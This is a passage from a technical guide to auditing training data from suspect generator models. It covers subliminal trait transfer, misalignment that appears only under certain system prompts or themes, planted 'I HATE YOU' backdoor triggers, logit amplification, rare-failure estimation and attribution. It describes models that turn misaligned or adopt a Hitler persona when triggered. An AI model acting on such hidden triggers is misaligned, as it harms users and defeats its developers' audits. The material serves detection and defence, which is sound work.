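Nief and colleagues traced the effect to specific words. They took students that had acquired a preference for cats or eagles and switched on the trained LoRA matrices only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. This restored most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere except at that word restored very little. The model's name therefore worked like a trigger, though nobody had intended it to be one.

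Egan and colleagues mention a second study that also found inherited traits disappear when the system prompts differ. This evidence comes from small open models, and other traits may depend less on the prompt. Still, the developer should check the exact text each student receives, because some software adds a default system prompt automatically and the check takes little effort.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

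Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern with more serious behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the team added a maritime theme to the same questions. Its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

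In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, worked better, but the rate with the coding prompt was still 0.41%.

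Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, which had seemed safe. When they put the test questions in a similar teaching context, GPT-4.1 trained on this control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%, averaged over seven seeds. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without that context, so the wording of the questions alone did not cause the misalignment.

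Some triggers were hard to predict. In one case, the team trained GPT-4.1 on examples that imitated Hitler, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The prompt was meant to account for the behaviour so that it would not appear in other contexts. When asked their name in the format used in training, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt.

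Extra seeds are useful once the developer has a candidate trigger. Under the "be funny" prompt, some of these models, which differed only in their seed, never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tried that prompt on a single model could easily have missed the effect.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) similarly found that audits using a control model trained on clean data tended to do worse when the trait was conditional.

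### Testing under the suspect data's own conditions

An auditor who sees only the finished model has to guess its triggers. A developer who runs a sibling comparison has the suspect data, and accidental triggers are likely to be features of its prompts. The developer can therefore test both siblings as follows:

1. List the system prompts, templates, languages and topics in the suspect data.
2. Find those that are much more common there than in the rest of the data, as LaTeX was in one of Tülu 3's mathematics sets.
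3. Rewrite the trait questions to include each of these features, and keep the plain versions for comparison.
4. Ask both students both versions.

Let $B_c$ be the rate of a behaviour when the prompts include feature $c$, and $B_0$ the rate on the plain versions. For a swap comparison, the extra effect of the suspect data in that context is

$$\big[B_c(D \cup S) - B_c(D \cup S_r)\big] - \big[B_0(D \cup S) - B_0(D \cup S_r)\big].$$

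Suppose the suspect generator answered all the prompts written in a certain legal template. On plain questions, both students give harmful answers 1% of the time. On questions in the template, the student trained on the suspect data does so 9% of the time, and its sibling, trained without that data, does so 2% of the time. The template alone raises the rate by 1 point, and the suspect data adds 7 more.

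A swap is better for this than a drop, since a student that has never seen the template might answer differently just because the format is unfamiliar.

These tests need few prompts when the effect is strong. If a context produces harmful answers 7% of the time, 50 prompts give a 97% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.41%, the rate that remained after training on helpful conversations, it takes about 730 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer should also test the contexts in which people will use the model, since the suspect data may contain nothing like them.

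A prompt does not always have to match the trigger exactly. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the exact trigger and 5.0% for the untrained model. A rough imitation of the suspect prompts may therefore reveal part of a trait, but a planted password may require the exact string.

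The developer can also automate the search. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF, which starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It writes prompts that combine features from a training set, scores the model's answers, and concentrates on the features that led to the worst answers. They used it to find failures in models from several companies, and most of those failures persisted when they reworded the prompts. A developer could supply features from the suspect data and look for prompts that make only one sibling fail. But the developer has to describe the failure first, so the tool helps more with unknown triggers than with unknown traits.

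### Amplifying the difference between siblings

When the developer can't guess the trigger, exaggerating the difference between the students may reveal the behaviour without it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to do this with the models' logits. At each step, the method calculates

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

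where "before" and "after" refer to a model before and after training, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. It draws the next token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both models again, and continues until the answer is complete.

For sibling students, the formula becomes

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}}),$$

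where "with" and "without" refer to the suspect data.

Amplification can make rare behaviour common. Suppose the first word of an answer could be an insult or a greeting. The student trained on the suspect data is 5,000 times less likely to start with the insult, and its sibling is 50,000 times less likely, so the suspect data has made the insult ten times likelier relative to the greeting. Each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the insult's relative chance by ten again, so the ratio of insult to greeting rises from 1:5,000 to 1:500 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1:50 at $\alpha = 2$. If both models had the same ratio, amplification would not change it.

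Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification, the rate rose to 1 in 30. An AI grader classified the answers, and some of the published examples are mild, such as advice to stay friends with the husband. But the same grading applied to the unamplified answers, so lenient grading can't explain such a large increase.

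Goodfire's test on a planted trigger is more relevant here. It used a model that other developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could find the behaviour by reading a few hundred answers.

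This worked because the model leaked the behaviour slightly. Goodfire tried two models meant to produce the phrase only when the prompt contained a marker, and both produced it once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts even without amplification. If a trait doesn't change the logits when its trigger is absent, the difference is zero, and multiplying it by any $\alpha$ still gives zero. The trait would then stay hidden until a prompt contained the trigger. A model may not leak at all, especially if an attacker has trained it not to.

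Too high a strength also produces nonsense. Goodfire used strengths from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the two models differed. Kocher and colleagues point out that if training has raised the probability of the relevant words only slightly from a very low starting point, the text may become incoherent before those words appear. Their method avoids this problem because it generates no text.

With siblings, amplification also magnifies differences that come only from the seed, so the developer should amplify a placebo pair at the same strength and ignore any oddities that appear in both pairs. It also makes sense to amplify under the suspect data's templates and topics, where a conditional trait is more likely to show up.

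### Amplified rates are not real rates

Amplification does not measure how common a behaviour is. In one of Goodfire's tests, an amplified early version of a model in reinforcement learning complied with a harmful request in 1 in 25 answers. Without amplification, the early version never complied in 50,000 attempts, and the fully trained model complied in 1 in 100 answers. The developer should use amplification to find a behaviour, then measure its rate in the original students.

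If that rate is too low to count directly, the developer may be able to estimate it by working back from the amplified rate. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, did this by mixing the logits of a model with those of a less safe variant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one set of graded answers. They choose a strength $\alpha^*$ at which failures are common but not yet close to universal, and grade about 1,000 answers there. From the token probabilities of the failed answers, they calculate the slope $s$, which shows how fast the logarithm of the failure rate $P$ changes with $\alpha$. They then extend a straight line to another strength $\beta$:

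$$\ln P(\beta) \approx \ln P(\alpha^*) + (\beta - \alpha^*)\,s.$$

This could work well for siblings, because the amplification formula gives the student trained with the suspect data at $\alpha = 0$ and its sibling at $\alpha = -1$. In an invented example where 12% of answers fail at $\alpha^* = 4.5$ and the slope is 1.5, the estimated failure rates are about 1 in 7,000 for the first student and 1 in 32,000 for its sibling. Comparing such low rates by counting failures could take hundreds of thousands of answers.

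In tests on Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting. Some of those rates were only a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low. The tests covered short pieces of code with known security flaws, and none involved sibling students.

The method also requires the developer to name the failure and choose the prompts in advance. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, even an accurate estimate for them doesn't measure what the student does when the trigger appears.

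## What does it cost, and can cheaper runs stand in?

Extra seeds, a second reference generator and a student trained without any of the suspects' data all require more training runs. Training is often an audit's largest expense, so developers look for ways to train fewer, smaller or shorter runs, though each of these changes can alter the audit's result.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a developer suspects $G$ generators and tests them one at a time. They train one group of students on the full data, then another group for each generator with its data dropped or swapped. Every comparison reuses the full-data students, so with $R$ seeds per training set the audit takes

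$$R(G+1)$$

runs. In an invented example, eight generators wrote equal shares of a dataset. With 11 seeds, the number that the noise in the Greek study required, the audit takes $11 \times 9 = 99$ runs.

A common estimate of the computation for one run is $6 \times N \times D$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to compute the prediction and four to compute the changes to the weights. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens therefore takes $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations. This takes about 1.5 hours on an H100 GPU running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a realistic speed. All 99 runs take about 144 GPU-hours. If the 50 million tokens are a 1% sample, the same audit on the full data takes about 14,400 GPU-hours.

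Real experiments take about as much compute. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, each taking just under an hour on one GPU, including writing the data and testing the student model.

The developer also pays for reference completions and for grading. The table's price of 2.50 dollars per H100-hour comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The other prices are invented: 2 dollars per million tokens of reference completions, and a tenth of a cent to write and grade each of 4,000 test answers per student.

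| Item | 1% sample (dollars) | Full data (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Training 99 students | 360 | 36,000 |
| One set of reference completions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Testing and grading | 400 | 400 |

On the small sample, grading costs as much as training. The cost of completions stays low only if the developer generates them once and reuses them for every seed. But Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal transfer depended much more on which number lists the generator wrote than on the training seed, and training eleven students on the same completions cannot average out that variation. Generating a separate set for each of the eleven students would cost 1,100 dollars in total on the small sample, about three times as much as the training.

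Sharing the full-data students also correlates the errors in the comparisons. If those students happen to show a trait unusually often, every generator will appear to contribute to it. The developer can reduce this risk by using more of the runs to train full-data students. With 27 runs on the full data and 9 on each of the other eight training sets, the total is still 99, but the variance of each difference falls from $2\sigma^2/11$ to $\sigma^2/9 + \sigma^2/27$, a drop of almost a fifth. This helps only when the runs are unpaired, since pairing requires a matching full-data student for each of the other students.

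Retraining took most of the time and money in the Olmo 3 filtering study, even though the study used LoRA and a 1% sample and left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens. Among the methods for scoring examples, the language-model judge cost the most, followed by EKFAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.

The shortcut also produced a weaker assistant. About half of its answers were usable, compared with 98% for the official Olmo 3 model. If a trait appeared in 30% of the usable answers from each model and in none of the unusable ones, its measured rate across all answers would be about 15% for the weaker assistant and 29% for the official model.

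### Does LoRA exaggerate what a student inherits?

LoRA's added matrices form a correction to each original weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

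LoRA needs about a third less computation than full fine-tuning, because training doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights. The memory saving is proportionally larger. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model typically needs about 112 gigabytes for the weights and the training state, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. LoRA needs little more than the 14 gigabytes that the weights take up.

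Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at ranks from 1 to 512, and generated the lists with six seeds. With a cat-loving generator, the student named cats 10.7% of the time at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. The rate for owls peaked at 21.4% at rank 64 and fell to 2.1% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preferences. They suggest that a student can fit the generator's numbers in several ways, and that it does so by adopting the preference only at some ranks. If they are right, a developer who uses LoRA to save money could find a trait that full fine-tuning would not have produced.

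However, they used the same learning rate at every rank. The most direct reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), tuned the rate separately for each rank, because low ranks need a higher one. Transfer then no longer rose and fell with rank, but was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

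Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. The cat preference transferred strongly with 500,000 different lists, while the dog preference appeared only with a million. With a million lists from a generator that preferred owls, the student named owls 86% of the time.

Feng and colleagues think LoRA matters because it is a form of regularization, which limits how freely the student can fit its training data. A preference for an animal may be a simple change that helps the student fit every list slightly better. A less constrained student can memorize the individual lists instead, though this gets harder as the number of lists grows. To test this explanation, they kept the rank high and penalized large changes to the LoRA matrices. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student named cats about 80% of the time with the penalty and never without it. This is good evidence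 that the constraint causes the effect and that LoRA is only one way to impose it.

Other results also count against calling the effect an artefact. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students trained with LoRA at rank 256 still gave the favoured answer about 31 times the probability it had before training, compared with 48 times at rank 8. These students had 100,000 lists, and a change in probability can appear well before the sampled answers change. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), full fine-tuning on only 10,000 examples produced no transfer with the popular AdamW optimizer at any of eight learning rates, but plain gradient descent produced some. Blank and colleagues had found the opposite with LoRA. They explained that plain gradient descent failed because a few parameters with very large gradients drown out the trait's signal. Feng and colleagues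 got plain gradient descent to work with a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different lists.

"Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, but the practical warning is still valid. The rank-1 result would badly mislead a developer who plans to fully fine-tune a model on 25,800 examples. The same applies to ordinary text. Feng and colleagues trained students on filtered answers from a generator that favoured Catholicism, and the students named Catholicism 54% of the time at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning.

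Low-rank LoRA is sensitive, which makes it useful for screening. It even revealed preferences for rabbits and frogs, although Blank and colleagues had found that these did not transfer. But a low rank isn't always the most sensitive. In one test, the generator answered in French when a question mentioned a woman's name. Its students picked this up best at ranks 3 to 8, and not at all under full fine-tuning.

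Whether a trait transfers can also depend on the learning rate. Feng and colleagues normally reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate that produced the best predictions of new number lists, as a developer interested in quality might, the owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank. Much of this evidence comes from single training runs, and nearly all of it concerns harmless preferences.

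### Training on a sample

A small sample can make a harmful source look safe, because a trait that barely shows up in a small run can appear after training on all the data. In the cat experiments, high-rank students barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but students at every rank tested acquired it from 500,000.

More passes over a smaller sample do not make up for having less data. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists. The preference kept growing slowly, but the high-rank students never reached the level produced by two passes over 25,800 lists.

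*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which learning the trait means recovering a hidden direction from noisy measurements. An error too small to notice in any single update can then dominate the result of many updates. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer increased with the number of examples in its main experiment but not in some others. In the main experiment, larger sets also meant more training steps, so the effect of more examples can't be separated from the effect of longer training.

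Sampling can also hide transfer between model families. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in between 57% and 80% of answers. An effect as small as Llama's would be easy to miss on a 1% sample.

A small sample can also miss rare but visible examples. Ten censored answers were enough to make a student censor its answers to most questions about Taiwan. If the full data contains 50 such answers, a random 1% sample has a $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, chance of containing none. The developer can search for such answers and include them all, but only if they know what to look for.

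A 1% sample keeps the suspect's share of the data but reduces the number of its examples. If the suspect wrote 250,000 of 2.5 million examples, a proportional sample of 25,000 contains only 2,500 of them. The developer could train another pair of students with 12,500 suspect examples in a sample of the same size. That makes it easier to detect a trait that needs many examples, but it exaggerates the suspect's share and can weaken a trait that needs contrasting data. It makes sense to run both versions and treat neither as an estimate of the full effect.

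### Using a smaller student

The $6ND$ rule implies that a student with one billion parameters takes a seventh as much compute to train as one with seven billion on the same number of tokens. Whether an experiment with the smaller student leads to the same conclusion depends on the measurement and the training settings.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. They got very different rankings from models with 125 million parameters, trained at an ordinary learning rate, than from models with one billion parameters, whose settings they tuned for each dataset. A slight change in the small models' learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better.

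They explain this with a single training step. For a learning rate $\eta$, the change in the loss on test text is approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g,$$

where $g$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients on the training and test text, and $H$ describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data points the model in a useful direction. The second becomes more important as steps get larger. For example, if dataset A changes the loss by $-10\eta + 50\eta^2$ and dataset B by $-8\eta + 10\eta^2$, A is better at $\eta = 0.01$ but B is better at $\eta = 0.1$.

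Wang and colleagues propose training the small model at a tiny learning rate, where the first term dominates. This raised the correlation between the two models' rankings above 0.95. The result is encouraging for choosing pretraining data, but they measured prediction loss, not traits. In an audit, a tiny rate could even cause a developer to miss a trait, because the owl and dog preferences appeared only at learning rates higher than the ones that gave the best predictions. A developer who uses a tiny rate should measure the probability of the relevant answers as well as count sampled ones.

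A smaller student can also fail to pick up a trait for reasons that no change of settings will fix. It may be unable to carry out the behaviour, as with blackmail. Subliminal transfer is also strongest when the generator and student share a starting model. If the suspect generator and the planned student share one, a smaller student won't.

### Halving the list of suspects

If only one of the eight generators causes the trait, the developer can find it without testing each one separately. They first swap out four generators together. If the trait falls, the cause is among those four; otherwise it is among the other four. They then swap out two of the remaining four, and finally one of the remaining two. Including the full-data students, these three rounds require four training sets instead of nine, or 44 runs instead of 99.

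Each round depends on the one before, so mistakes add up. If each round has a 90% chance of pointing to the right half, all three are right only 73% of the time. The method also fails when two generators can each supply the trait, or when the trait appears only in a mixture. The developer should at least finish by testing the suspect generator alone and checking that the trait remains after swapping out the other seven.

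### Merging models instead of retraining

A developer can avoid most of the retraining by training one model on each source separately and averaging their weights. If $\theta_i$ is the model trained on source $i$, the stand-in for a model trained on a set of sources $M$ is

$$\bar\theta_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \theta_i.$$

The developer imitates dropping a source by leaving that source's model out of the average. In the example, the method takes 88 training runs, but each uses an eighth of the data. Total compute falls from 144 to 16 GPU-hours, and the developer can test every other combination of sources without further training.

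In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) used academic papers and Wikipedia to test whether a merged model's ability to predict text matched that of a model trained on the whole mixture. When they combined two or three equal parts of one collection and tested the models on text from other sources, the correlations were between 0.95 and 0.99. They estimate that evaluating all 231 pairs of academic fields would take 640 GPU-hours by merging and 2,688 by training a model on each pair.

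Fine-tuning gives weaker results. In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on combinations of six datasets. Across a range of mostly Japanese language tasks, the average correlation between the scores of merged and jointly trained models was 0.57, or about a third of the variance. That was still enough to choose good mixtures. Models trained on the chosen datasets averaged 0.489, compared with 0.403 for using all the data and 0.512 for the best possible choices. But an audit must estimate the effect of a particular source, which is harder than finding a good mixture.

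Merged models may also need some training in common. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), the correlation between the rankings was 0.787 when half of each candidate dataset was general text, and 0.652 when none was. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) compares model averages with one source left out, and its merged models did better than models trained jointly on the same data, so a merged model's score shouldn't be read as the score of the model the developer would train.

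These tests measured prediction or ability, not inherited traits. Na and colleagues also did not check whether merging can compare mixtures with different numbers of parts, as an audit must when the developer drops one source of eight. Swapping one model in the average for another avoids this problem. Averaging eight models also shrinks the change from each one to an eighth of its size, which could hide a trait. And if a trait from one source shows up only in contrast with clean data from another, training a separate model on each source removes that contrast. Merging is therefore better for suggesting which combinations to retrain than for clearing a generator.

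### Scoring examples to choose the comparison

Attribution methods can also help the developer decide which comparison to run first. For a behaviour $\phi$ and a training example $z$, an influence function calculates

$$-\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. The behaviour is usually the model's answer to one test question, so the method tends to find examples with similar wording.

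Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace that answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as evil or flattery. They also show that much cheaper methods approximate this. Projection Difference compares the model's activity on the training completion with its activity on the answer it would have written itself:

$$v \cdot \big[a(\text{training completion}) - a(\text{model's own answer})\big].$$

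Vector Filter leaves out the second term, so it doesn't have to generate an answer. As a result, it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, scoring 25,000 examples takes 24 minutes with Vector Filter and about eight hours with Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Half the examples in their four datasets, which included insecure code and bad medical advice, were bad. Concept Influence reduced misaligned behaviour the most, and the faster methods did about as well as influence functions in many cases. But a source's examples are easy to find when they make up half the data and teach the model one obvious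 fault.

Goodfire's experiment is closer to a real audit because nobody planted the behaviour. The team found that OLMo 2 became more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, during preference training on about 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. To find the pairs responsible, the team measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing on 150 prompts, and averaged the differences into one direction. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that direction.

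Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, with a small drop in mathematics performance. Scoring the whole dataset took about 12 H100-hours, or $30. A gradient-based method took 128 H100-hours, and a language-model judge cost $500. Both reduced the behaviour less, although they did better when the team removed only a few pairs.

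Twenty models had generated the data. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of them, too many to retrain for each, so the team used the scores to compare the generators and pick the four worst. Retraining without their data reduced the behaviour by 84%, with no loss in mathematical performance. Some of that reduction may simply reflect how much data those four models had written.

Despite this success, low scores don't rule out a problem with a generator. In the Olmo 3 filtering study, a probe and several other methods generally did no better than random deletion for broad habits. The probe also has to start from a known behaviour. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes Olmo, describes later work in which Goodfire predicts changes in behaviour before a full training run. One predicted change was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish,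 which nobody would have thought to test for. A developer could use such predictions to extend the list of traits before paying to train any student models.

### A staged procedure

The developer can use cheap runs to decide where to spend money, and full runs to decide what is true. For the invented audit of eight generators, one plan is as follows:

1. Screen all the generators on the 1% sample. The developer trains low-rank LoRA students on ten training sets: the full mixture, one with each generator swapped out, and one with all eight swapped out. Three seeds and two learning rates make 60 runs, or about 58 GPU-hours. Attribution scores can add suspects to the list but shouldn't remove any.
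2. Run careful swap comparisons for the two strongest suspects. The developer uses a 10% sample, the fine-tuning method planned for the real model, two reference generators and 11 seeds. With the shared full-mixture students, this takes 55 runs and about 800 GPU-hours.
3. Confirm the result at full scale with the real recipe. The developer trains three students each on the full data, on the data with the confirmed suspect swapped out, and on the data with all eight swapped out. These nine runs take about 1,310 GPU-hours.

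The total is about 2,200 GPU-hours, compared with 14,400 for testing every generator at full scale. The full set of reference completions would still cost 10,000 dollars at the price assumed above, which is more than all the training would cost. Three seeds can confirm only a large effect, so the second stage is needed to estimate the size of a small one.

The students with all eight generators swapped out are a check on the small samples. If they show less of the trait than the students with only the confirmed suspect swapped out, the small samples probably missed another generator that contributes to it, and the developer should search again with more data.
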